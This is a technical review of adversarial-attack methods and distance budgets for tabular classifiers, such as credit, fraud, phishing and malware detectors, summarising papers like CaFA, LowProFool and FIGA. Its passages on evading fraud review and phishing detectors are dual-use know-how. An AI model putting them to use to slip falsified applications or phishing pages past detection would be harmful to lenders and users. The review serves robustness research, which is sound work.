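For numerical columns, however, the L0 count does not limit the size of a change. An L0 budget of 1 lets the applicant raise a stated income from 50,000 to 1,000,000 dollars. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and lists four earlier tabular attacks that use the L0 count. The count also stays the same as a changed value moves further, so it gives a gradient attack no direction, and the attack needs a separate rule for choosing features.

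Statisticians have long used the Gower distance, named after John Gower, for records of mixed type. It averages one score per feature:

d(x, x′) = (1/m) · Σ s_i

where m is the number of features. For a numerical feature, s_i is |Δx_i|/R_i. For a categorical feature, s_i is 1 if the category changed and 0 otherwise. Adding 75,000 dollars of income and four accounts to the invented application gives (0.075 + 0.1)/4 = 0.044, and switching from renting to a mortgage gives 1/4 = 0.25.

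The Gower distance removes the factor of √2 and the arbitrary numbering. However, any category change still adds as much distance as a change of 1,000,000 dollars in income, so a budget large enough for one category change would still let income cover its whole range. An analyst can weight the features differently, but then has to justify the weights.

With separate budgets for numerical and categorical features, an attacker can't trade one kind of change for the other. If an evaluator allows each numerical feature to change by up to 0.1 of its range and allows one category to change, the attacker can add 100,000 dollars of income and four accounts and switch to a mortgage, but can't give up the category change to add more income. The drawback is that the evaluator has to choose and report two limits instead of one, and can no longer describe the model with a single curve of robust accuracy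 against ε.

### Searching numbers and categories together

*Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses separate budgets for numerical and categorical features in a white-box attack called M-Attack. The attack limits the sum of absolute changes to the numerical features (the L1 norm) to ε₁, and the number of changed categories to ε₂.

M-Attack adjusts the probability of each category, because a feature can't change from "rent" to "mortgage" in small steps. It starts with a probability of 1 on the applicant's real category and might later assign 0.6 to "rent" and 0.3 to "mortgage". The network receives categories drawn from these probabilities, and a technique called Gumbel-softmax lets the attack compute a gradient through the random draw. Each iteration updates the numerical features and the probabilities together. At the end, M-Attack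 draws a series of complete records and keeps the one that scores best.

A count of changed categories has no useful gradient, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They sum −log(p) over the categorical features, where p is the probability remaining on the original category, and penalise the sum when it exceeds a threshold. If p is 0.9, the term is 0.105, close to the expected 0.1 changes. If p is 0.1, the term is 2.3, although one feature can add at most one change. The penalty overcounts changes that are nearly certain, so the attack enforces the limit on changed categories only approximately.

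Even two small budgets can allow an unusual record. Xu and colleagues give the example of an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from "child" to "parent". Only one category changes, but the resulting combination is rare. They therefore penalise a mixed form of the Mahalanobis distance, which scales changes by the spread of the data and accounts for correlations between features. They compute these correlations over numerical and one-hot columns together, so the penalty can reflect how age and family status vary together.

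The experiments used small neural networks trained on three datasets: card transactions (108 numerical and 32 categorical features), Home Credit loans (73 and 28) and online advertisements (13 and 7). An attack counted as a success only if the network misclassified the record and a detector did not flag it. The detector estimated the distribution of the clean data and flagged any record whose likelihood was below the 10th percentile for clean records. M-Attack succeeded more often than the baselines on the transactions and the advertisements. On the Home Credit data, every method had a high success rate.

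The baselines changed the numerical features first and the categories afterwards. In a further test on 100 records per dataset, all methods had the same limits ε₁ and ε₂, and M-Attack reached a higher average loss at similar Mahalanobis distances. Because the limits were equal, this is good evidence that searching both feature types together helps. It is weaker evidence about what a realistic budget would be, because a count treats every category change as equally difficult and the L1 budget depends on how the analyst scales the numerical columns.

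### CaFA: a bound on numbers and a count of features

CaFA combines a limit on the size of numerical changes with an effort to change few features. Ben-Tov and colleagues call their distance the standardized L-infinity norm:

max over ordered features of |δ_i / R_i|

where δ_i is the change in original units. Ordered features are continuous values and whole numbers. Categorical features, including flags, don't enter the maximum at all. For the ordered features, this is the same as an ordinary L-infinity norm after min-max scaling.

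The search within this bound, TabPGD, adapts PGD as follows:

1. It starts from a random permitted record within the bound.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss and moves each ordered feature by α · R_i · sign(g_i), where g_i is the feature's gradient entry. The step is thus the same fraction α of every range.
3. It rounds whole-number features to whole numbers.
4. It adds each category's gradient entry to a running total over all iterations and selects the category with the largest total, so the record always has exactly one category per feature.
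5. It returns any value that has left the feature's permitted range or the ε bound to the nearest limit, and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the record.

Ben-Tov and colleagues set ε to 1/30 and α to ε/100, and run 100 iterations. In the loan example, each step would change income by about 333 dollars, and the total change could reach about 33,000 dollars. The number of open accounts could change by at most 40/30 = 1.33, which allows a change of one account. Home ownership could switch to any category.

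| Budget | Income | Open accounts | Loan term | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5, one-hot, one feature alone | 500,000 dollars | 20 | fixed | fixed |
| L-infinity, 0.1, one-hot | 100,000 dollars | 4 | fixed | fixed |
| L0 count of 1, one feature alone | any value | any value | either | any |
| CaFA, 1/30 | 33,000 dollars | 1 | depends on its type | any |

CaFA's bound is much tighter than an L2 budget of 0.5 for income and accounts, and much looser for home ownership. The bound also depends heavily on how the analyst labels a column. If the analyst treats the loan term as a category, the attack can switch it freely, but if the analyst treats it as a whole number of months with a range of 24, the bound allows a change of only 0.8 months, so the term can't change. The same is true of any whole-number feature with a range below 30. The ranges are still sensitive to extreme values,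 so the typing error that turned one income into 10,000,000 dollars would raise the income limit to about 333,000 dollars.

### Freezing features one at a time

TabPGD can still change every feature at once. A second procedure, which adapts an L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner, reduces the number. After each run of TabPGD it scores every feature that can still change:

p_i = g_i · δ_i / R_i

The procedure freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again, for up to 30 rounds or until it stops making progress. If g_i is the gradient per scaled unit, the score estimates how much the change to that feature raises the loss. For a categorical feature, the procedure adds the scores of all its one-hot columns.

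Suppose TabPGD has added 33,333 dollars of income and one account, and switched the applicant from renting to a mortgage. Let the scaled gradient be 3 for income, 2 for accounts, −0.2 for "rent" and 0.3 for "mortgage". The scores are 3 × 0.033 = 0.1 for income, 2 × 0.025 = 0.05 for accounts, and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for home ownership. The procedure freezes the number of accounts first because it has the lowest score.

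The category scores highest here despite its small gradient, because each of its two columns changes by a full unit while no ordered feature can move by more than 1/30. The freezing will therefore tend to keep category changes and discard numerical ones. Results on the phishing data fit this. Before CaFA corrected the records to satisfy constraints, the successful and valid ones had on average 2.07 changed features, and their largest ordered change averaged only 0.0005 of the range, although 0.033 was allowed. Stopping at the first misclassification also keeps changes small, but most of the attack's effect probably came from category changes, which the ε bound doesn't limit.

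### What the experiments found

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on the phishing websites (10 features, 5 categorical), bank marketing (11 features, 4 categorical) and Adult (13 features, 7 categorical) datasets. They attacked an MLP (a standard fully connected neural network) and TabNet (a network designed for tables).

They also mined about 5,000 rules per dataset, each forbidding a combination of values, and used a solver to make the attacked records obey the rules. The table gives the share of test records that the MLP misclassified and that satisfied the rules. C-PGD is the gradient attack and MoEvA2 is the gradient-free search from the 2021 framework by Simonetto and colleagues.

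| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD with solver | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with freezing and solver | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| PGD with solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |

CaFA also beat MoEvA2 on TabNet, by 44.1% to 37.3% on the phishing data, 17.6% to 12.6% on the bank data, and 43.7% to 30.7% on Adult. The rules are imperfect, since 5% to 15% of the genuine test records broke at least one.

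The size of the gap also depends on the rules. With a different, generally more permissive kind of mined rule, PGD with a solver reached 67.1% on the phishing data, while CaFA reached 87.6%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA changes 15 to 30% of the features on average. In their detailed MLP results, it changes 18 to 26% before the solver corrects the records and 25 to 37% afterwards, because the solver changes further features. Without freezing, TabPGD with the solver changes 39 to 61%. Freezing lowers the success rate by 8.5 percentage points on the phishing data and by almost nothing on the other two datasets.

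Whether CaFA's perturbations are smaller than MoEvA2's depends on the measure. On the phishing and bank data, MoEvA2 changed about one feature fewer per record than CaFA did with freezing, but its largest change to an ordered feature was several times bigger. The better attack on the phishing data therefore depends on whether the attacker finds it harder to alter many features or to make large changes. On Adult, CaFA was lower on both measures.

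### Is PGD with a bound of 100 a fair baseline?

The PGD baseline used an L-infinity bound of 100 and a step size of 1, but the paper doesn't give the unit of the bound. If the inputs were scaled from 0 to 1, the bound would have no effect. If they were in their original units, it would allow age to change by 100 years but allow only a small change in an amount of money.

Ben-Tov and colleagues chose each attack's settings to maximize its rate of valid successes, so the loose bound was meant to help PGD. Before the solver corrected its output, PGD made the MLP misclassify every record in all three datasets, but fewer than 5% of the records it produced satisfied the mined rules. This is good evidence that plain PGD mostly produces invalid records, even with a loose bound.

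The two attacks searched different sets of changes, so the comparison doesn't show that TabPGD searches better within a given set. It is also a poor way to compare the size of their changes, because an attack limited to 1/30 of each range will usually make smaller changes than one with a bound of 100, however well either searches.

A more informative comparison would run PGD on min-max scaled features with the same ε of 1/30. TabPGD's step for continuous features is then identical to PGD's, so any remaining difference would come from how TabPGD treats categorical and integer features. Because the published results include no such run, part of CaFA's advantage over PGD may come from scaling the steps, which evaluators who already scale their data would get without CaFA.

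### From altered records to real websites

Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether attackers could carry out the changes. They took 11 real phishing websites from a public archive, computed each site's features, and ran several attacks against their own phishing detector. They then tried to edit each page and its address by hand to match the altered record.

The best version of the attack succeeded for 6 of the 11 sites (about 55%), and the edited pages looked the same as before. With so few sites, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 80%. The detector was also a network the researchers had trained themselves, not a commercial product with other checks around it.

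The study is still useful because it compares scaled distances with the work needed to make the changes. The researchers found that limiting numerical changes kept edits to a site's address minor, whereas a drastic change might have required buying a new domain. Changing fewer features reduced the kinds of work needed and made more of the records possible to build. The mined rules did not improve on freezing alone, because they missed some of the finer dependencies between features.

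The researchers also found some edits much simpler than others, although the L0 count treats every changed feature equally. An evaluator can instead assign each category change its own cost in money, but this requires a price for each change.

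## Distances weighted by feature importance

A lender may know which fields a loan officer reads closely even if it cannot put a number on every change to an application. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) use this idea to define a distance in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. In their example, a bank customer enters false information to get a loan and has to convince an expert as well as the model. They argue that the expert concentrates on the few fields that matter most for the decision, such as income. An attacker should therefore leave income alone and change something like the number of pets, even if the total change has to be larger.

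Their distance is a weighted L2 norm in which the weights v_i represent importance:

‖v ⊙ r‖₂ = √( Σ (v_i · r_i)² )

where r_i is the change to feature i and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Suppose the weights in the invented loan data are 0.4 for income and 0.1 for open accounts. Moving accounts across their whole range is a scaled change of 1, which the weight reduces to 0.1. Adding 250,000 dollars of income is a scaled change of 0.25, which also comes to 0.1. One extra account now uses as much budget as 6,250 dollars of income, compared with 25,000 dollars under plain min-max scaling.

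The weights also change which features the best attack uses. Suppose the loss for the class "approve" is linear, falling by 3 per scaled unit of income and by 4 per scaled unit of accounts, and the attacker needs to lower it by 2. The shortest change under L2 moves each feature in proportion to its slope. Under the weighted norm, the shortest change moves each feature in proportion to its slope divided by the square of its weight.

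| Distance minimised | Income | Accounts | L2 length | Weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | +240,000 dollars | +12.8 | 0.40 | 0.101 |
| Weighted L2 | +23,000 dollars | +19.3 | 0.48 | 0.049 |

The weighted attack halves the weighted length and increases the L2 length by a fifth. It also leaves the applicant with about 29 open accounts instead of 10. The method assumes that a loan officer would find this less suspicious than $240,000 of extra income.

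### How LowProFool works

Ballet and colleagues call their attack LowProFool, short for "low profile". It has no fixed ε. Instead, it looks for a small weighted change that the model misclassifies, by minimising

L(x + r, t) + λ · ‖v ⊙ r‖₂

where t is the class the attacker wants, L is a loss that falls as the model moves towards that class, and λ determines how heavily the attack penalises changes to important features. The attack has four steps:

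1. It computes the absolute Pearson correlation between each feature and the label, and rescales these values so that the list of weights has length 1. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.97 and 0.24, still in a ratio of four to one.
2. Starting from r = 0, it repeatedly subtracts α times the gradient of the whole expression from r.
3. After each step, it clips the altered record so that every feature stays between its minimum and maximum in the data.
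4. After N iterations, it returns the misclassified record with the smallest weighted norm.

Suppose the unrescaled weights are 0.4 for income and 0.1 for accounts, with λ = 5 and α = 0.01. The penalty is zero at the start, so the first step follows the loss alone and adds 30,000 dollars and 1.6 accounts. After that step, the penalty rises by 1.90 per scaled unit of income but only 0.16 per scaled unit of accounts. This leaves net slopes of 1.10 for income and 3.84 for accounts, so the second step adds 11,000 dollars and 1.5 accounts.

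The printed formula for the weights divides the correlation vector by its squared norm, which would not give a vector with norm 1. The published FGSM results suggest that the experiments used weights with norm 1. FGSM changes every column by the same amount, so under those weights the weighted norm of its perturbation should equal the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of features. The two published ratios, 0.289 and 0.218, match 12 and 21 features almost exactly. The scaling matters to anyone reusing the attack, because a given λ penalises changes more heavily when the weights are larger.

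### LowProFool against DeepFool and FGSM

Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on four credit datasets: German Credit, Australian Credit, Default Credit Card and Lending Club. They treated whole-number features as continuous and dropped categorical features without a natural order, which would exclude a feature like home ownership. On each dataset they trained a fully connected network, attacked 250 test records, and used another 50 to tune the attack.

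The main comparison was with DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly approximates the network with a linear model and takes the shortest step to that model's decision boundary. The lengths in the table are averages over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Success, LowProFool / DeepFool | L2 length, LowProFool / DeepFool | Weighted length, LowProFool / DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
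| Default Credit Card | 85.6% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

On every dataset, LowProFool's perturbations are 20% to 60% shorter than DeepFool's in weighted length, but longer in L2 length. This is expected, because each attack minimises the distance on which it does better. The averages also slightly favour LowProFool because they leave out the records on which it failed, which probably needed large changes. A fairer comparison would multiply every column by its weight before running DeepFool, so that both attacks minimise the same weighted distance.

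The experiment shows that the networks could usually be fooled without large changes to the highly correlated features. Ballet and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the features the networks rely on and those an expert would consider important. If the two sets agreed closely, features with low weights would have little effect on the prediction.

FGSM is too weak to be a very useful baseline. It succeeded on 19.2% of the German records, 58.8% of the Default Credit Card records and none of the records in the other datasets. Its average L2 change on the German data was 19.7, but two records with 12 features scaled from 0 to 1 can be at most 3.5 apart. If Ballet and colleagues scaled the features that way, many of FGSM's successes were far outside the permitted ranges.

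A weighted length of 0.014 is hard to interpret on its own, so Ballet and colleagues compared it with the weighted distance from each record to its nearest neighbour. The average attack's length was about 6% of that distance on Default Credit Card, 23% on Lending Club and 43% on German Credit. On Australian Credit it was nearly four times that distance, so an altered application was typically further from the original than the nearest real applicant was.

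Comparing the size of a perturbation with the distance between nearest neighbours gives readers a sense of scale that ε alone does not. However, nearest neighbours get closer as a dataset grows, so the same perturbation would look larger in a larger dataset. The weights also affect both distances, so a large change in a low-weight feature can look small compared with the gap between neighbours, even if no real applicant has the resulting value.

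### Separating what people check from what the model uses

LowProFool uses a single weight to represent both the importance of a feature and the chance that someone checks it. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, separated the two for fraud detection. Their norm is

n = ‖ p · ( αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv] ) ‖

where p is the list of changes, h is 1 for a feature that people check and 0 otherwise, v is the feature's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. A checked feature has a weight of α + βv, and an unchecked one has a weight of β(1 − v). The table shows the weights for four invented cases with α = β = 0.5.

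| Feature | Checked | Importance to the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Home ownership | yes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Open accounts | no | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Loan term | no | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Importance raises the weight of a checked feature but lowers the weight of an unchecked one. Cartella and colleagues want the attack to change unchecked features that affect the model and avoid those that have little effect. This weighting helps guide a search, but it makes n a poor measure of visibility. In the example, a change to the loan term counts four times as much as an equal scaled change to open accounts, although nobody checks either.

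They tested the norm on the German Credit data, treating rejected applications as fraud. The model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and provides no useful gradient, so they used three attacks that only query the model. They assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 features, including the loan's purpose and amount, and that applicants cannot edit four, such as age and credit history. The attacks targeted 82 applications that the model had correctly rejected, and succeeded on all of them in every run below. The table gives the total number of changed fields.

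| Attack | Checked fields, ordinary norm | Checked fields, custom norm | Checked fields, custom norm and editing rule | Non-editable fields, custom norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 | 63 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 | 159 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 | 37 |

The custom norm reduced the changes to checked fields by 64% for the Boundary attack and by 16% for the other two. The choice of attack mattered at least as much, because ZOO changed fewer checked fields with its ordinary norm than the Boundary attack did with the custom one. Weights also cannot replace a ban on impossible changes. All three attacks kept changing fields that applicants cannot edit until Cartella and colleagues added an explicit editing rule (last column).

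One ZOO attack changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the rejection threshold of 0.192. Cartella and colleagues consider such an attack very hard to notice. But a lender that holds the account could look up its status.

They also submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 automatically. Nobody reviewed those 6, so they can't show whether the norm hides changes from people. The result suggests that human scrutiny may matter less than is assumed in the argument for weighting, since an attack that lowers the score enough can avoid human review.

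### Changing the most important features instead

Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, explicitly reject the advice to change only unimportant features. Their attack, FIGA, ranks the features by importance and moves the top n towards the average of the class it wants to imitate. It needs no gradient, only the features' definitions and average values. After min-max scaling, each chosen feature moves by

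(ε / n) · Σ x_i

where the sum runs over the record's own scaled values. The invented applicant's values add up to 1.3, so with ε = 0.1 and n = 2, income may change by 65,000 dollars and accounts by 2.6, which FIGA rounds down to 2. If the same applicant had asked for a 60-month loan, the sum would be 2.3 and the permitted change in income would be 115,000 dollars. The budget thus depends on how the analyst codes features that the attack does not touch.

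Most of the tests were on phishing detectors. On the main dataset, FIGA fooled two neural networks and a logistic regression completely with ε below 0.6. It also reached success rates of 96% to 99.5% against three tree-based models, but only with ε = 4, the largest value tested. At that setting, the attack may try to move the features by four times the record's total. The average success rate across datasets and models was 94%.

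The changed rows of numbers may not correspond to a working website. To build real pages, Gressel and colleagues only added elements to the page code, such as invisible links and images, and then recomputed the features. The success rate fell to 13% on average, ranging from 1.4% for logistic regression to 24% for a decision tree. The paper's introduction gives the average as 52%, but its abstract and the six separate results support 13%.

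FIGA and LowProFool contradict each other less than they appear to, because the human sees different things in the two cases. A loan officer reads the income field itself, while a phishing victim sees the finished page but not the count of links, which was the top feature in one of the rankings. Adding hidden links changes that count without changing the page's appearance. A feature's importance to the detector is therefore a poor predictor of what the victim will notice.

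Gressel and colleagues tried five ranking methods in FIGA and found that the choice mattered much less than n and ε, with almost no difference on the models that were easiest to fool. They did not report a run with randomly chosen features or the least important ones, which would have tested the ranking directly. The experiments therefore do not show that FIGA works because it chooses important features.

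### Do the weights measure scrutiny?

The case for importance weights assumes that people check important features more closely. This is plausible for income, but loan officers may also check whatever is easy to verify or looks odd. An application listing 30 pets might attract attention even though pets have nothing to do with repayment. Scrutiny can also shift, because investigators have a reason to start reading a field they used to ignore if fraudsters begin exploiting it.

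Even if officers concentrate on important features, correlation can miss them. Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships, so if applicants with very few accounts and those with very many both tend to default, the correlation may be close to zero. Rare warning signs also get low weights. Suppose one application in a thousand shows a recent bankruptcy, all of those applicants default, and 20% of applicants default overall. The correlation between bankruptcy and default is only 0.06, although an officer would probably notice that field immediately.

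The way lenders collect data can make this worse. The Lending Club records contain only accepted loans, as Simonetto and colleagues note. If the lender had rejected most low-income applicants, income would vary less among borrowers and might correlate less with repayment. The fields the lender screened most strictly could then get some of the lowest weights.

Ballet and colleagues say they chose correlation to model the expert's knowledge because it is simple, and acknowledge that there are other ways to do it. He and colleagues point out that this choice limits LowProFool to numerical features. Another importance measure could handle categories, but it would still describe the data or the model rather than what people check.

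A feature with a low importance weight can still be expensive to change. An applicant's age may have little connection with repayment, but falsifying it can require a forged identity document. Weights that represent these monetary costs must be based on information other than feature importance.

Very small weights are especially risky because the best weighted step divides each slope by the square of the weight. Halving a weight therefore quadruples that feature's movement relative to the others. With a weight of zero, only the feature's range limits its change. Ballet and colleagues require every weight to be positive, but a correlation can still be tiny. With the roughly 700 German Credit records left for training, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so an analyst cannot reliably tell a true value of 0.01 from one of 0.03. Yet that difference would change the feature's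 relative movement ninefold. In Cartella and colleagues' norm, the weight falls to zero for an unchecked feature with an importance of 1, the feature that affects the model most. Setting a minimum weight, or limiting each feature's change separately, would reduce this risk.

Tests with human checkers could settle much of this, but none of these three papers includes one on altered records. Ballet and colleagues used correlations in place of expert judgment, and Cartella and colleagues assumed a list of checked fields. Gressel and colleagues write that most tabular datasets would need a domain expert to judge whether a change is noticeable. They did open 100 altered phishing pages and found them identical to the originals, but they were looking at finished pages rather than records, and they knew what they had changed. The later benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025) evaluates the trade-off between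 attacks' effectiveness and their imperceptibility, but the result depends on how well its imperceptibility measure reflects what people notice.

*How Real Is Real?* (2024) offers a template for such a test from image research. It proposes a 13-minute online study, with 690 participants planned for three attacks, who must first pass checks for colour blindness and comprehension. A tabular version would need loan officers or fraud investigators rather than the general public. They could review a mix of genuine and altered applications, without seeing the originals of the altered ones, and the study could record which fields they question. The weights could then be based on those answers instead of on correlations.

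### LowProFool under an L2 budget of 0.5

Simonetto and colleagues later compared LowProFool with C-PGD and with CAPGD, their improved version of C-PGD. They used their own rule for success, which requires a valid, misclassified record within an unweighted L2 distance of 0.5. CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls, carries part of each step into the next, and repairs broken equations between features as it runs. It starts from both the original record and a random point.

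Across four datasets and five network designs, LowProFool succeeded on 3 original records and C-PGD on 132. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and 6,597 others. LowProFool lowered robust accuracy in only one of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, from 69.5% to 69.2%.

The mismatch between distances can explain some failures. LowProFool makes longer L2 changes to avoid important features, so some of its records may exceed 0.5. In the 2019 experiments, however, its changes on Lending Club had an average L2 length of only 0.124, with a standard deviation of 0.168. If its changes were about as long in the 2024 study, most of its loan records would have passed the distance test. This evidence is indirect, because the two studies prepared the data differently and attacked different networks.

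Constraint violations are a more likely explanation for the results on the loans. LowProFool keeps each feature within its range but ignores equations between features, such as the one for the monthly instalment. In the 2021 framework, constraints alone reduced plain PGD's score on the loans to zero, even though its distance matched the budget.

CAPGD shows the same effect on the botnet data. With all 360 constraints, it fooled none of the five networks. When Simonetto and colleagues kept only the 34 limits on packet size, one network's robust accuracy fell from 95.1% to zero. They did not repeat this test with LowProFool.

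LowProFool's settings may also have hurt it. Simonetto and colleagues gave it plenty of iterations (20,000, compared with 10 for the other gradient attacks), but they used λ = 8.5 on every dataset, whereas Ballet and colleagues had tuned the attack on validation records. With that λ and a weight of 0.4, changing income alone is worthwhile only if the loss falls by more than 3.4 per scaled unit. In the invented example it falls by 3, so the penalty would outweigh the benefit.

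An evaluator could separate these causes by reporting how many LowProFool records fool the network, how many of those stay within 0.5, and how many satisfy the constraints. The published count of 3 combines these tests. It is good evidence that LowProFool, as published, is a poor way to test models whose records must satisfy such constraints, but weak evidence against importance weights. CAPGD can work with other distances, so running it with a weighted norm would test the weights without LowProFool's other weaknesses.

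## Distances scaled by the spread and correlation of the data

Min-max scaling ignores where most records lie within a feature's range. On the invented loan data, an L2 budget of 0.5 therefore allows a change of 8.3 standard deviations in income but only 4 in open accounts. The income change would place an ordinary applicant among the highest earners in the table. If the budget is meant to keep altered records from standing out, it makes sense to compare each change with how much the feature usually varies.

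### Four measures of spread

An analyst can divide by the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) or the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) instead of the range. Suppose the loan data has 10,000 applicants whose incomes follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed amounts of money, with a median of $46,000. The middle half of applicants earn between $27,000 and $79,000.

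| Divisor | Income | Accounts | Income change equal to one account | Income divisor if a clerk types 10,000,000 for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1,000,000 | 40 | 25,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Standard deviation | 60,000 | 5 | 12,000 | 116,000 |
| Interquartile range | 52,000 | 7 | 7,400 | 52,000 |
| Median absolute deviation | 23,000 | 3 | 7,700 | 23,000 |

The typing error nearly doubles the standard deviation but leaves the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation unchanged, because these two depend only on records near the middle. A budget of 0.5 permits 500,000 dollars of extra income when scaled by the range, 30,000 when scaled by the standard deviation, and 11,500 when scaled by the median absolute deviation.

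The two robust divisors fail on columns where most records share one value. If 90% of applicants have no past bankruptcies, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation are both zero, so the analyst cannot divide by them. The standard deviation is still nonzero, but dividing by it makes changing a rare flag a very large distance. Flipping a flag that is set on one record in 1,000 is a change of 32 standard deviations, compared with 2 for a flag set on half the records. The large distance is reasonable when an attack adds a rare warning sign, but removing one is also a change of 32, even though removal makes the record look more ordinary and is what a fraudster would want.

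All four divisors also assign the same distance to equal changes in a skewed feature, even when those changes shift applicants' ranks by very different amounts. An extra 60,000 dollars moves the median applicant to about the 85th percentile, but moves someone on 400,000 dollars only from the 99.7th to the 99.8th. Taking logarithms before scaling reduces this difference.

### The Mahalanobis distance

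Scaling each column separately also ignores how columns vary together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, report a correlation of 0.62 between the amount of credit and the repayment period in the German Credit data. Large loans with long terms are therefore more common than large loans with short terms. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

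d(δ) = √( δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ )

Here δ is the list of changes and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. If the features are uncorrelated, the distance equals the L2 norm after dividing each change by its standard deviation. For two features with correlation ρ and changes of a and b standard deviations, it becomes

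d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

| Change in amount and period, in standard deviations | L2 length | Mahalanobis distance, ρ = 0.62 | Mahalanobis distance, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.41 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| +1, −1 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 6.32 |
| +1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 3.20 |

The first two changes have the same L2 length, but with a correlation of 0.62, the change against the correlation has about twice the Mahalanobis distance of the other. Raising the amount alone also uses more of the budget than raising both features together. A Mahalanobis budget therefore allows larger changes when an attack follows the correlation between features. This keeps records plausible but conflicts with the aim of changing few features.

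The formula measures the size of the change, not how unusual the resulting record is. Suppose an applicant is two standard deviations above average on both features. Raising both by one standard deviation makes the record more unusual and lowering both by one makes it less unusual, but either change has a distance of 1.11. An evaluator who wants to limit how unusual the altered record is should instead measure its distance from the average record, μ, by replacing δ with x + δ − μ.

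The one-hot columns of a categorical feature add up to 1, so Σ has no inverse until the analyst drops one column or adds a small constant to its diagonal. Extreme values also distort Σ, as they do the standard deviation.

### Training against non-uniform changes

Erdemir and colleagues use these ideas in adversarial training. They replace the usual bound ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that determines which changes use more of the budget. They compare six versions.

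| Version | Choice of Ω | Changes that get more room |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | identity matrix | none |
| Pearson | diagonal, proportional to 1/\|correlation with the label\| | features that correlate with the label |
| SHAP | diagonal, proportional to 1/\|Shapley value\| | features that contribute most to the network's output |
| Mask | changes only to selected features | features that attackers are known to alter |
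| Mahalanobis | ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹, with Σ from all training data | changes that follow the data's correlations |
| Mahalanobis, target class | the same, with Σ from the class the attacker imitates | changes that follow that class's correlations |

The Pearson version reverses LowProFool's weights. It allows larger changes to important features during training, so that the network learns to resist changes where they affect its output most.

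The training attack takes ordinary PGD steps and multiplies the whole change δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖ whenever ‖Ωδ‖ exceeds ε. This rescaling gives the nearest permitted point for an ordinary L2 bound, but generally not for a Mahalanobis bound. With a correlation of 0.62 and ε = 1, it shortens a change of (1, 0) to (0.78, 0), while the nearest permitted point is about (0.84, 0.09). If the loss gradient is also (1, 0), the best permitted step is (1, 0.62), which raises the loss by 1 instead of 0.78.

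This projection therefore shortens changes that break a correlation, but never adds the change in the correlated feature that would make the record plausible. In a linear model, where the gradient has the same direction for every record, the bound would affect only the length of the attack. If an analyst matched the average lengths, as Erdemir and colleagues do, uniform and Mahalanobis training would produce the same altered records. In a neural network, the gradient varies between records, so the bound can shorten some changes more than others.

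Erdemir and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian data, a smaller Mahalanobis budget guarantees a higher probability density, which they call consistency. However, they evaluate the density at the change δ rather than at the altered record, so the proof does not guarantee that the altered record is typical.

### Results on malware, credit and spam

The experiments used four-layer networks and features scaled by their standard deviations. During training, the attack altered 90% of the records in the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as malware, and none in the other class. Erdemir and colleagues chose ε separately for each version so that the average L2 length of the changes was about equal across versions. The table shows the share of altered malicious records that the network still detected.

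| Test | Average L2 length in training | Standard training | Uniform | Mahalanobis, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| German Credit | 0.3 | 60% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| German Credit | 1 | 60% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| Twitter spam | 0.7 | 17.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
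| Twitter spam | 1 | 17.5% | 87.3% | 92.5% |

The malware tests are the most realistic because the attacks edited actual files. The Windows attacks added bytes to malicious programs without changing what the programs do, producing 9,000 altered files. The attack on PDF files, EvadeML, could also remove and swap objects. Mahalanobis training helped in both cases, and accuracy on unaltered files was about the same as with uniform training.

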